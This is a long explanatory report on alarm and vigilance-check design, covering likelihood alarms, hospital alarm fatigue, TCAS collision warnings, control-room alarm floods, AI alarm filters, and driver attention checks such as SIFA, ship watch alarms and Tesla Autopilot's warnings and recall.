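The pilots had an extra colour to interpret and almost nothing to gain from it, because the top state was about as trustworthy as the binary alert had been. In Berlin, the top state was twice as trustworthy as the binary alarm.

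### Do more stages help?

In a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff, people classified shapes as friends or foes with the help of alarms that had two, four, six or eight levels. They performed better with the four-level and eight-level alarms than with the two-level one, but performance did not differ significantly among the four-, six- and eight-level alarms.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested the question in Berlin with 44 students, who had the same two tasks and no way to check the alerts. The new four-state alarm split warnings into amber and yellow. Its red alarms were true 88% of the time, its amber warnings 50% and its yellow warnings 18%.

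| Alarm | Typical responses |
|---|---|
| Binary | 38 of 68 alarms |
| Three states | 16 of 16 red alarms, 12 of 52 warnings |
| Four states | 16 of 16 red alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings, 1 of 34 yellow warnings |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-state alarm and the most with the binary alarm. Almost all the improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the alarms, and neither did their performance on the ordering task, in contrast to the earlier experiment. The students also largely reduced the four states to two, treating yellow like green and amber much like red.

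The students might therefore have done as well with a binary alarm set at the threshold between yellow and amber. Zirk and colleagues tested this with 60 students and could analyse data from 59. One group had the usual binary alarm with a low threshold, one had a stricter binary alarm, and two had likelihood alarms with three or four states. About 69% of the stricter alarm's alerts were true.

Students with the strict binary alarm missed significantly fewer faulty containers than any other group and distinguished good containers from bad ones most accurately, even though the alarm was designed to stay silent for about seven of the 30 faulty containers. They responded to every alarm and took no action when it was silent. The other alarms warned of more faulty containers, but students ignored so many of these warnings that they missed more of the containers. Overall accuracy was better with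 the four-state alarm than with the ordinary binary one, but the three-state alarm was not significantly better. Ten of the 14 students with the four-state alarm ignored nearly all the yellow warnings.

### What the strict alarm's success depends on

The points system in these experiments made weak warnings worth ignoring. Students lost two points for an unnecessary repair and two for a missed fault, so an alert was worth answering only if it was more likely to be true than false. The ordinary binary alarm was true 43% of the time, so the best strategy was to ignore it, which led to about 30 errors per 100 containers. With any of the other three alarms, the best strategy led to about 18 errors. Students may have done best with the strict alarm because it was obvious that they should follow it. In a plant where a missed fault is a hundred times as bad as a needless check, ignoring a warning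 that is true 18% of the time would be a serious mistake.

The base rate of 30% matters even more. The researchers chose it to get enough faults into a two-hour session, and they acknowledge that real dangers are usually much rarer. If the same alarms were used for a danger with a base rate of 1%, only about 5% of the strict alarm's alerts and about 14% of the red alarms would be true. Operators would probably ignore many of both. A designer could raise the threshold until most alarms were true again, but the alarm would then miss far more than seven dangers in 30.

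Zirk and colleagues recognise that few developers would deliberately build an alarm that misses dangers, because they could be liable for the misses. They see medicine as a possible exception because a patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a stricter alarm might sound later but still catch the problem. They also suggest letting operators set the threshold themselves, and cite evidence that people given the choice prefer stricter alarms. For most other settings, they recommend alarms with four states as a compromise.

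### Telling people the odds

An alarm can also state its reliability in numbers. Du and colleagues had 60 participants steer simulated drones while looking for a person in the drones' photographs. They could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic detector announced "Danger" when it found someone, and the researchers told each participant about its reliability in one of three ways:

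- its overall success rate, 74% or 90%;
- the chance that an alert was right and the chance that a silence was right;
- the share of threats it detected and the share of safe scenes it correctly passed over.

With the less reliable detector, participants who knew the chance that a silence was right trusted silences 84% of the time, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall success rate and 38% for those who knew the detector's hit and correct-rejection rates. This last group had the lowest total scores because its members kept leaving the steering task to check photographs. The groups did not differ in how well they detected threats.

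Du and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid giving operators only hit and correct-rejection rates, and the result supports that. Their view of ideal behaviour is less convincing. They consider 84% close to optimal because 92% of the silences were right, which implies that a person should check the other 8%. But participants could not know which silences were wrong, so aiming for 92% is another case of probability matching. Whether to check every silence or none depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed threat would do.

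Other displays of this type have had mixed results. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, displaying a neural network's confidence helped people decide when to rely on its advice. In a 2017 study by Fletcher and others, rings around simulated sonar signals showed the likelihood of a target but did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

A confidence score on an AI system's output works as a likelihood alarm when reviewers use it to choose which outputs to check. The score has to reflect how common errors are where people use the system. With the illustrative hit and false-alarm rates from earlier, about 80% of flagged outputs would contain an error in a test set with a 30% error rate, but only 9% would in everyday work with a 1% error rate. Reviewers who expected 80% would soon start ignoring flags. Reviewers also treat high confidence like the absence of an alarm,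 so they are least likely to see errors the system makes confidently.

### Where the misses go

Likelihood alarms shift misses into the low-likelihood states. In the 44-student experiment, the response counts imply that people with the three-state alarm missed about 12 or 13 of the 30 faulty containers, all but one of which had come with a warning. With the binary alarm they would have missed about 14, so the warnings changed the kind of alert people ignored more than the number of faults they missed.

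A likelihood alarm is most useful when its top warning is correct much more often than a binary alarm and operators can easily check the middle, amber warning. Under these conditions it saves time without leading to more errors, as it did for the participants in Berlin who could look at the raw data. If a danger develops slowly, the display can also keep an amber warning visible until the operator has a free minute. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people would still check amber warnings after months in which nearly all of them were false.

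Where operators cannot check an alarm and have to decide at once, a binary alarm with a higher threshold may work better, as long as the organisation can accept the dangers it misses. A four-state alarm lets the organisation avoid admitting that it accepts misses, because every danger above the lowest threshold produces an alert. But if operators ignore yellow alerts, the designer can count a danger as detected even though nobody acted on it.

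## Staged and prioritised alarms in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms

Unlike likelihood alarms, most working alarm systems grade how bad a danger would be or how soon it will arrive. They use three methods that people often run together:

- Priority by consequence ranks alarms by the harm that could follow if nobody responds, so a stopped heart outranks a loose sensor.
- Escalation makes an alarm stronger as the danger nears or goes unanswered, which produces a staged alarm.
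- Suppression silences alarms that a known event has made irrelevant. If an operator has just switched off a pump, a low-flow alarm on its pipe adds nothing.

A high priority doesn't mean that an alarm is probably true, and hospital monitors show how far apart the two can be.

### Priorities on medical equipment

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, sets priority by how bad the harm could be and how fast it could develop:

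| Possible harm | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

Immediate harm usually develops too fast to correct by hand, while prompt harm usually leaves time to do so. The scheme is therefore based on consequence and urgency, not likelihood. The current version, IEC (2020), combines the second edition of 2006 with amendments from 2012 and 2020. The IEC committee planned a third edition for after 2024.

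### What intensive-care monitors produce

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one of their alarms about every four minutes.

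Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six audible types and found that 88.8% were false. One patient produced 45% of the alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too. Top-priority alarms were also often false, including two thirds of those for a stopped heart and 87% of those for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm.

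Many true alarms also needed no action. Of 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms, 502 were true, and 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Drew and colleagues describe a death, publicised in 2010, at a prestigious American hospital. The patient's monitor had repeatedly sounded an alarm for a low heart rate before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing it. Federal investigators cited alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly, less often or not at all after being exposed to many alarms that needed no action.

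### Whether needless alarms slow nurses down

In 2015 Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, tested for alarm fatigue by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' condition in intensive care, and 1.0% on an ordinary ward, called for any action. The researchers counted the needless alarms from each child over the previous two hours. They then timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in after the next potentially critical alarm. Their statistical model gave these response times:

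| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The pattern fits alarm fatigue, but the sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the child was. A nurse may also have learned, correctly, that one child's sensor keeps slipping. On the ward, the median response was slightly faster after the most alarms than after the fewest. The overall difference came from the slowest quarter of responses, which took at least 58 minutes after the most alarms and at least 18 minutes after the fewest.

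The same team's 2017 study filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours, during which only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered those alarms in under a minute on average, and takes this as evidence that they predict well which alarms matter. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports response times of 1.2 minutes for lethal rhythm alarms and 10.4 minutes for others. Nurses therefore seem to prioritise alarms rather than simply stop noticing them.

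However, the way researchers classify alarms may make the nurses look better than they were. The 2015 study counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment, or should have. A nurse who arrives quickly may treat a brief drop in oxygen that would have ended by itself, so an alarm that would have counted as needless counts as actionable. HealthExec also reports that response time grew by 15% for every hour of the shift. If that increase compounds, a nurse takes more than four times as long to respond in the twelfth hour as in the first.

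### Delays, wider limits and tiered notification

Many alarms stop by themselves within seconds, so the simplest remedy is to wait before sounding them. In 2009 Görges and others recorded 1,214 alarms in an intensive-care unit and calculated that a 19-second delay would have removed about two thirds of those that staff ignored or that led to nothing. In a cardiac unit, Drew and colleagues counted 6,196 alarms triggered by a shift in part of the heart trace that can indicate poor blood supply. The shift matters clinically only if it lasts at least a minute, and 91% of the alarms were shorter. A one-minute delay would be reasonable for these alarms, but not for one that signals a stopped heart.

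Hospitals can also widen alarm limits. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies. In one study on a children's unit, changing the heart and breathing limits by about 15% cut needless alarms by up to 43%. In another, alarms increased after staff fitted the limits to each patient. None of the nine was a large multicentre randomised trial, and few measured patient outcomes, so the evidence for fewer alarms is stronger than the evidence for safer care.

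Teaching nurses to manage alarms may not restore good responses. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, ineffective responses, such as silencing an alarm without looking for its cause, fell only from 61% to 53% after intensive-care units introduced the manual. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an intensive-care unit where, as the title indicates, switching off several types of alarm, delaying oxygen alarms by 10 seconds and training staff were not enough to solve the problem.

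Tiered notification sends an alarm to the assigned nurse's phone, then to a colleague if the nurse does not acknowledge it, and then perhaps to the nurse in charge. This helps when the first nurse is busy with another patient, but it can also lead each person to assume that someone else will go. Hospitals often introduce it along with other changes, so its separate effect is hard to measure. The phone message can also leave out the alarm's priority. On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, the message contained only a room number and the word "monitor", so nurses could not tell a dangerous rhythm from a slightly fast pulse.

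Software can escalate in a similar way before it alerts anyone. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (2024) describes a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It registers a warning whenever the estimated probability passes 0.5, but raises an alert only after several warnings within a set period. Requiring several warnings cut the false-alarm ratio from 21.39% to 3.18%, but sensitivity fell from 93.05% to 88.19%. For every 1,000 patients with sepsis, about 49 more would get no alert, and the others would get theirs later. The published percentages imply that half the test patients had sepsis, so the share of false alerts would be much higher on an ordinary ward.

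### Collision warnings in the cockpit

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners ties its stages to the time left before two aircraft are closest:

time left ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close by a quarter of a nautical mile every second. Above 20,000 feet, the collision-avoidance system TCAS issues a "traffic advisory" about 48 seconds before they would meet, when they are 12 nautical miles apart, and a "resolution advisory" at about 35 seconds, when they are just under 9 apart. TCAS also checks the difference in height, and it uses a minimum distance to catch aircraft that converge slowly. At lower altitudes, where aircraft routinely fly closer together, the times shrink to as little as 25 and 15 seconds, because longer ones would produce constant needless alerts around airports.

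Pilots respond differently to each stage. After a traffic advisory, they look for the other aircraft and get ready, but do not manoeuvre. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, which they should start to follow within about five seconds. A crew that ignores the traffic advisory therefore still has time to act on the resolution advisory. In hospitals, nurses often have no separate action to take for a yellow alarm, so they gain little by answering it early.

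A staged alarm can still fail if people don't know whether it takes priority over other instructions. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, a controller told a Russian crew to descend while their collision avoidance system, TCAS, was instructing them to climb. They followed the controller and hit a cargo aircraft that was descending as its own TCAS had instructed. All 71 people on both aircraft died. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the TCAS instruction, called a resolution advisory, if it conflicts with the controller's.

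TCAS also suppresses some alerts. It gives no resolution advisories within about 1,000 feet of the ground, where a sudden descent could be more dangerous than the traffic, and terrain warnings take priority over its alerts.

### Alarm floods in control rooms

In a plant, one fault can trigger hundreds of alarms. When a large pump stops, flow falls, temperatures rise, protective systems shut down other equipment, and each of these changes may set off an alarm. Industry guidance, chiefly the American standard ISA-18.2 and a guide from the users' association EEMUA, defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In normal operation, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes and can manage at most two over long periods. The San Francisco nurse with two patients gets about 2.6 every ten minutes on an average day, which is above that limit.

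Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. That is 25 a minute, too many for anyone to rank by reading them. British investigators criticised both the number of alarms and their poor prioritisation.

Prioritising alarms helps operators during a flood of alarms only if few are rated urgent. Industry guidance suggests rating roughly 80% of alarms as low priority, 15% as medium and 5% as high. Suppression reduces the number of alarms that sound: designers list the alarms that will follow a known event, such as a reactor shutdown, and the system silences them when that event occurs. The case for suppression is strong in a control room like the one NuScale planned, where alarms from one reactor's shutdown could distract the crew from the other eleven reactors.

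But silencing everything on the tripped unit could hide a second fault there. It is safer to silence only the expected alarms, and to raise a new one if an expected change, such as a fall in the reactor's power, does not happen.

### How stages lose their meaning

Staff tend to stop noticing early-stage alarms. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 94% of oxygen alarms were yellow, the lower priority, and 67% of the yellow ones ended without anyone silencing them. San Francisco's monitors displayed "Artifact", a silent message indicating a noisy heart signal, 538,277 times in a month. If the signal stays noisy, the monitor stops checking for dangerous rhythms and sounds a foghorn tone. A nurse who has learned to ignore the message may not act until those checks have stopped.

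People can also learn to wait for the last stage of an alarm before responding. This saves a lot of work when most early warnings resolve by themselves, and in TCAS the last stage still leaves time to act. In a hospital, the last stage may signal the cardiac arrest that the earlier ones were meant to prevent.

Alarm priorities also tend to rise, because a hospital may be blamed for a death if it leaves an alarm silent but is unlikely to be blamed for one more beep. San Francisco's hospital raised the alert for accelerated ventricular rhythm from the manufacturer's silent message to a two-beep warning. This produced 4,361 audible alarms in the month, about 95% of them false. None was associated with a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and guidelines recommend no treatment for the rhythm. The hospital did lower the priority of some other alarms, moving short runs of abnormal beats from crisis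 to advisory.

One patient there with lasting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, set off 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate hovered just above the hospital's limit of 130, and no one raised the limit or silenced the rhythm alarm. Drew and colleagues recommend signalling this rhythm only when it starts and stops. Staff may also lack the authority to make such changes. Nurses in Bonafide's hospital needed a doctor's order to change a limit, and *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that most Israeli hospitals have traditionally left alarm limits to doctors.

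### AI filters, and who checks them

Recent AI systems are meant to remove false alarms without losing true ones. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) reports about 5 and 17 times fewer alarms per bed-day than two standard severity scores, with sensitivity at least as high. However, it proposes no threshold for clinical use and calls for prospective studies. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026) reports a simulation in which the false-alarm rate fell by 38.4%. Sensitivity was 84.6%, so about 15 in 100 real events would have raised no alarm.

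A more accurate alarm system can still produce more alarms. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* (2025) compared an AI-assisted heart monitor with standard equipment. False red alarms fell from eight to one, and the proportion of yellow alarms that were false fell from 31% to 10%. But total yellow alarms rose from 581 to 1,879, so the number of false ones barely changed. The new monitor also correctly detected 364 red-alarm events, compared with 12 for the standard one, but 361 of them were episodes of extremely fast heartbeat.

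Suppressing alarms can hide the ones that matter most. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used model that updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Across 31,951 hospital stays, it would have raised about 24 false alerts for every true one. They then simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, which lowered its AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. AUC measures how well a score separates patients who develop sepsis from those who do not, and 0.5 is chance. They think early false alerts triggered mutes that hid later, relevant alerts. Since 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, an eight-hour mute could cover much of the dangerous period. The simulation may overstate the harm, because a correct first alert would already have warned the doctor.

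Staff also filter alarms themselves. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025) reports that nurses troubled by false alarms set the limits very high or low, or turned alarms off. An official filter can at least record the alarms it removes.

Somebody then has to review that record, and a small random sample gives little reassurance. If reviewers check *n* suppressed alarms and find no real danger, the share of suppressed alarms that were real could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. If they check 300 and find none, 1% could still be real, or 1,000 missed dangers among 100,000 suppressed alarms. The reviewers also need the original signals. In 8 of San Francisco's 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and lethal rhythm, only one of the seven heart traces was clean enough to show that the alarm was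 false, and bedside screens often did not display that trace.

Hospitals can find some of the filter's mistakes with less effort by reviewing every cardiac arrest and emergency transfer to see whether it had removed an earlier alarm. This finds the worst errors only after a patient has been harmed, so a new filter should first run in the background while staff still hear every alarm it would have removed.

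## Checks that the supervisor is awake and attentive

An engagement check is a device or prompt that tests whether a supervisor is present and attentive. Such checks are needed because even a well-designed alarm fails if the only person who could answer it is asleep. A sensor detects something the supervisor does, and the system infers from it whether they are attentive. If they seem not to be, the system issues a warning, and if nobody responds, it takes an action such as braking.

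The inference is the weak point, because every sensor measures something other than attention:

| Sensor | What it detects | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal or button | A press or release | A drowsy driver operates it by habit |
| Motion sensor | Movement in a room | A dozing officer shifts in a chair |
| Steering torque sensor | A turning force on the wheel | A hand resting still goes undetected, while a knee can pass |
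| Touch-sensitive wheel | Contact with the wheel | The driver holds the wheel and reads a phone |
| Camera | The direction of the head or eyes | The driver looks at the road and thinks about something else |

None of these sensors shows whether the person understands the situation. Halin and colleagues describe a theory in which drivers are attentive if they sample enough information to meet the current demands of driving. A glance may be enough on an empty road but not at a busy junction. Passing a check is therefore different from detecting a real hazard, and a study that measures one may reveal little about the other.

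### Train drivers who respond in their sleep

The old dead man's handle stopped a train if the driver let go, but a heavy object could hold it down. German railways replaced it with a device called SIFA, which Peter, Fuchs and colleagues tested in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (1983). The driver must hold down a pedal or lever and release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. Otherwise a lamp lights, a horn sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the train brakes after 35 seconds. Releasing the control for more than five seconds also stops the train.

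Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 drivers, who said that operating the device became "second nature" after several months. Some described drivers who still worked the control a few times before the horn sounded, even with their eyes closed or while snoring. Most drivers released it every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp would light, so they did not have to notice a signal.

Volunteers operated the pedal with their eyes closed in a dark, silent laboratory room while researchers recorded their EEG. One volunteer's recording showed long periods of drowsiness and light sleep, yet they kept releasing the pedal in time and received no warning. Alertness rose briefly around each release and then fell again. The room was more monotonous than a train cab, and the pedal was the volunteers' only task. The recordings therefore show that people can pass the check while barely awake, but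 not how often train drivers do.

A later experiment compared twelve train drivers who knew the device with twelve truck drivers who did not. Nine of the train drivers and four of the truck drivers fell into light sleep at least once. But the train drivers set off fewer horn warnings relative to how often they fell asleep, and truck drivers made all three of the errors that would have stopped a train. Experience with the device seems to have taught the train drivers to respond to it even during light sleep.

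Drivers can pass a vigilance check while awake but inattentive. Before two freight trains collided in New South Wales in 1997, the crew of one passed signals at danger, yet almost until the crash they kept acknowledging a device that required a button press every 60 seconds. Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000), in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, concluded that crews could operate the device largely automatically.

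After another fatal collision, in Kansas in 1997, NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999) called for a "cognitive alerter" that engineers could not reset by reflex. It was meant for locomotives without automatic systems for keeping trains apart. The US railway regulator had already approved funding for a prototype that would stop engineers from resetting their alerters while dozing, but the contractor withdrew because it expected those automatic systems to eliminate the market for the device.

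Other automation can pass the check for the driver. In 2014 two freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, after the engineer and conductor of one had fallen asleep, and both of them died. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, an automatic horn device had prevented the alertness device from working.

Checking more often would catch some lapses sooner. In Britain, *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) criticises a 60-second delay plus five seconds to respond, during which a train at 125 miles per hour travels more than two miles. But frequent checks can distract drivers. *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*, a confidential report to Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB), says that on long journeys the device can require a response every 25 seconds, and that drivers then look away from the track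 to see which light is flashing and may miss a signal. This is one person's complaint, not a measured effect, but it identifies a risk that counting correct responses would not reveal.

### Watch alarms on ships

Many ships have a bridge watch alarm, which sounds if the officer on duty does not move or press a button for a set time. If nobody responds, the alarm usually sounds elsewhere on the ship to wake the captain or another officer. Calling someone else makes sense because a ship cannot stop as quickly as a train and may not be safer if it does.

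JTSB's *Digest of Marine Accident Analyses* (2023) covers 45 accidents in Japan in which someone dozed off while on watch on a cargo ship or tanker. All but two of the ships were on autopilot, and all but two had only one person on watch. Forty ships had a watch alarm. It was switched on in 34 of them but failed to sound in 33, for these probable reasons:

| Probable reason | Ships |
|---|---|
| The sensor registered a dozing person's movements as normal activity | 16 |
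| The accident happened before the set time had passed | 9 |
| One of the two reasons above | 3 |
| Something covered the sensor | 2 |
| Faulty wiring | 2 |
| Unknown | 1 |

The figure of 33 failures out of 34 makes the alarms look less useful than they are, because the sample contains only accidents and leaves out every night when an alarm woke someone in time. The figures are better evidence of how the alarms fail than of how often. Most of the known causes were problems with installation and settings, which are easier to fix than sleepiness. On one ship that ran aground, the crew had set the alarm to seven minutes, long enough for the ship to travel 1.4 nautical miles at 12 knots. They later reduced the setting to three minutes.

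In another case, a watch alarm may have contributed to the lapse. A tired captain dozed off in his chair with the autopilot on, and his ship hit another. Investigators thought he was probably less alert because he believed the alarm would wake him. The alarm's sensor pointed too low and detected his body and leg movements as he slept, so the alarm did not wake him.

### Hands, eyes and escalating warnings

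Many cars with partial automation use a torque sensor to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel. The sensor is cheap and works in the dark, but it registers only force on the wheel, so it may warn a driver who is holding the wheel lightly and miss one who nudges it while watching a video. A camera is better at catching phone use because it can detect that the driver is looking down. However, darkness and sunglasses can interfere with it, and a driver who is looking ahead may still have no hand ready to steer. Using both sensors addresses some of these gaps, but a daydreaming driver could still pass both checks.

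*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tesla's Autopilot escalated its warnings in a 2020 Model 3. At the time, Autopilot relied on steering torque to monitor the driver and did not use the car's cabin camera.

| Stage | Warning or consequence | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| First reminder | Grey hands on the display, a request to turn the wheel slightly and a flashing blue light, with no sound | Up to about 15 seconds |
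| Second | The hands turn red, the light flashes faster and a tone sounds | Up to about 10 seconds, but 3 on average |
| Third | Two tones | Leads quickly to the last stage |
| Last | Large red hands and a continuous tone; the car slows and Autopilot becomes unavailable for the rest of the drive | About 9 seconds on average, together with the third stage |

The system could skip stages, and three sequences went directly from the first to the last. A driver could stop the process by moving the steering wheel or using a scroll button on it.

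A lockout prevents the driver from switching the automation back on. This is a sensible penalty for a driver who ignored warnings while using a phone, but it also forces a driver who has just woken up to drive manually. These two drivers are hard to distinguish by steering torque. For a driver who has fallen asleep, slowing the car matters more than the lockout, though a slow or stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard.

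### A month of attention reminders

Mueller and colleagues at IIHS and MIT studied 14 people who had never used partial automation, giving each a Tesla with Autopilot to drive for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage. Sixteen reminder sequences escalated to a lockout, twelve of them with the same driver.

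Escalated warnings fell from an estimated 4.2 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 1.5 in the fourth, but first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Drivers had learned to respond before the reminders escalated to tones and a slowdown, and they took shorter, more frequent breaks from supervising. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended than they had in the first week.

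First-stage reminders got about 0.4 seconds shorter, but drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand on the wheel in both the first week and the last. Mueller and colleagues say that drivers learned to respond faster, but some of the improvement may have come from drivers learning which movement the sensor would detect. Most drivers used their hands, but 126 reminders were stopped with a knee or another part of the body.

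The torque sensor also triggered many warnings when drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel. This was the case at the start of 80% of the sequences in the first week and 43% in the fourth. If those shares apply to all the first-stage reminders, the number that began with both hands off the wheel rose from about 160 to about 630, while the number that began with a hand on it fell from about 630 to about 475. The drivers seem to have become better at getting the sensor to detect their hands when they were holding the wheel, and much more willing to let go of it.

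Around first-stage reminders, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking away from both the road and the display in the fourth week than in the first. The share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by the same amount. These increases may not apply to whole journeys, because the study covered only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one. Unjustified warnings also became a smaller share of the total, so a larger share of warnings would have caught distracted drivers even if distraction had stayed the same.

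The reminders also drew drivers' eyes from the road, much as the Australian train driver complained. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it. They spent most of the difference looking at the display, where the reminder appeared. Each distraction was small because they looked back at the road afterwards, but these drivers received a reminder every few minutes.

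The study is good evidence that people adapt to a check within weeks. It is unclear whether the drivers were safer in the fourth week than in the first, because they had fewer long lapses but more short ones. The study also had no group that drove without reminders, and it measured how drivers responded to the reminders, not whether they noticed hazards.

The lockouts seem to have deterred at least some misuse. Nine of the sixteen happened in the first week and one in the fourth, but one driver had so many of them that the trend is weak evidence about drivers in general. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases only two seconds later. They may have wanted to carry on regardless or not understood the message.

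Annoyance helps explain why the last stage affects drivers more than the first. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which many regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not turn back on. Some were confusing a temporary suspension with a lockout, so the true figure is probably lower. A more unpleasant warning may get a faster response, but if it often goes off when drivers are holding the wheel, it also gives them a reason to look for ways around the sensor.

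### Tesla's recall of Autopilot

The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It concluded that the system's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for automation that needs constant supervision. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles, the figure given in ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, and changed their software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

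- an optional setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever, and that makes an accidental turn of the wheel cancel speed control as well as steering, so the car slows noticeably;
- stricter attention requirements near traffic controls away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the cabin camera is available;
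- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether these changes were adequate. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the new software. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. A driver who covers the camera for privacy, or to hide a phone, might therefore gain little from the recall. The single-pull setting was also off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change it while driving.

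The count of 20 crashes means little without the distance driven, so it does not show that the recall failed. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the new software, which would allow a comparison of crash rates. The type of crash also matters. Nine cars hit something in their path, which a more attentive driver might have prevented. Six lost grip on slippery roads, where a stricter attention check would probably help less, and in the other five the driver had accidentally turned off the automated steering. Crash data come closer to measuring hazard detection than a count of reminders does, but they don't show whether the driver failed to look, failed to understand or had no time to act.

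NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, which drivers still have to supervise. The agency moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

### Rules and ratings

European Union law requires two kinds of check in new cars. A drowsiness warning, which can work from the driver's steering without a camera, has been compulsory in all new cars since July 2024. A distraction warning, which follows the driver's gaze, became compulsory for new models on the same date and for all new cars in July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, it must warn a driver who has looked down for about 3.5 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 126 metres.

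The law also bars the warning systems from keeping more data than they need to work or sharing it with third parties, and requires them to delete it after processing. This should make drivers less inclined to cover the camera. But it also prevents researchers from simply using data from millions of cars to find out whether the warnings work, so they have to recruit volunteers, as Mueller and colleagues did.

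Cars that steer and control their speed at the same time can also come under UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024. Systems approved under it must monitor whether the driver is disengaged, escalate their warnings and try to stop the car safely if the driver does not respond. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe, introduced a scheme in 2026 that rewards cars for tracking the driver's eyes and head.

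In the United States, IIHS tested 14 partly automated systems in March 2024 and rated one acceptable, two marginal and the rest poor (Fortune, 2024). These ratings are based on a system's safeguards, such as how strongly it warns the driver. A good rating would therefore show that a car has the features IIHS thinks will help, but not that its drivers notice more hazards.

### Looking at the hazard and still hitting it

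Some checks seem to make people less sleepy. In an American field test, 102 truck drivers covered 2.4 million miles in trucks fitted with recording equipment, and those who used a prototype drowsiness warning device were less drowsy than those who did not. Drivers who liked the device tended to benefit more, although they may have liked it because it helped them. A less drowsy driver should notice hazards more easily, but must also realise that the automation will not deal with them.

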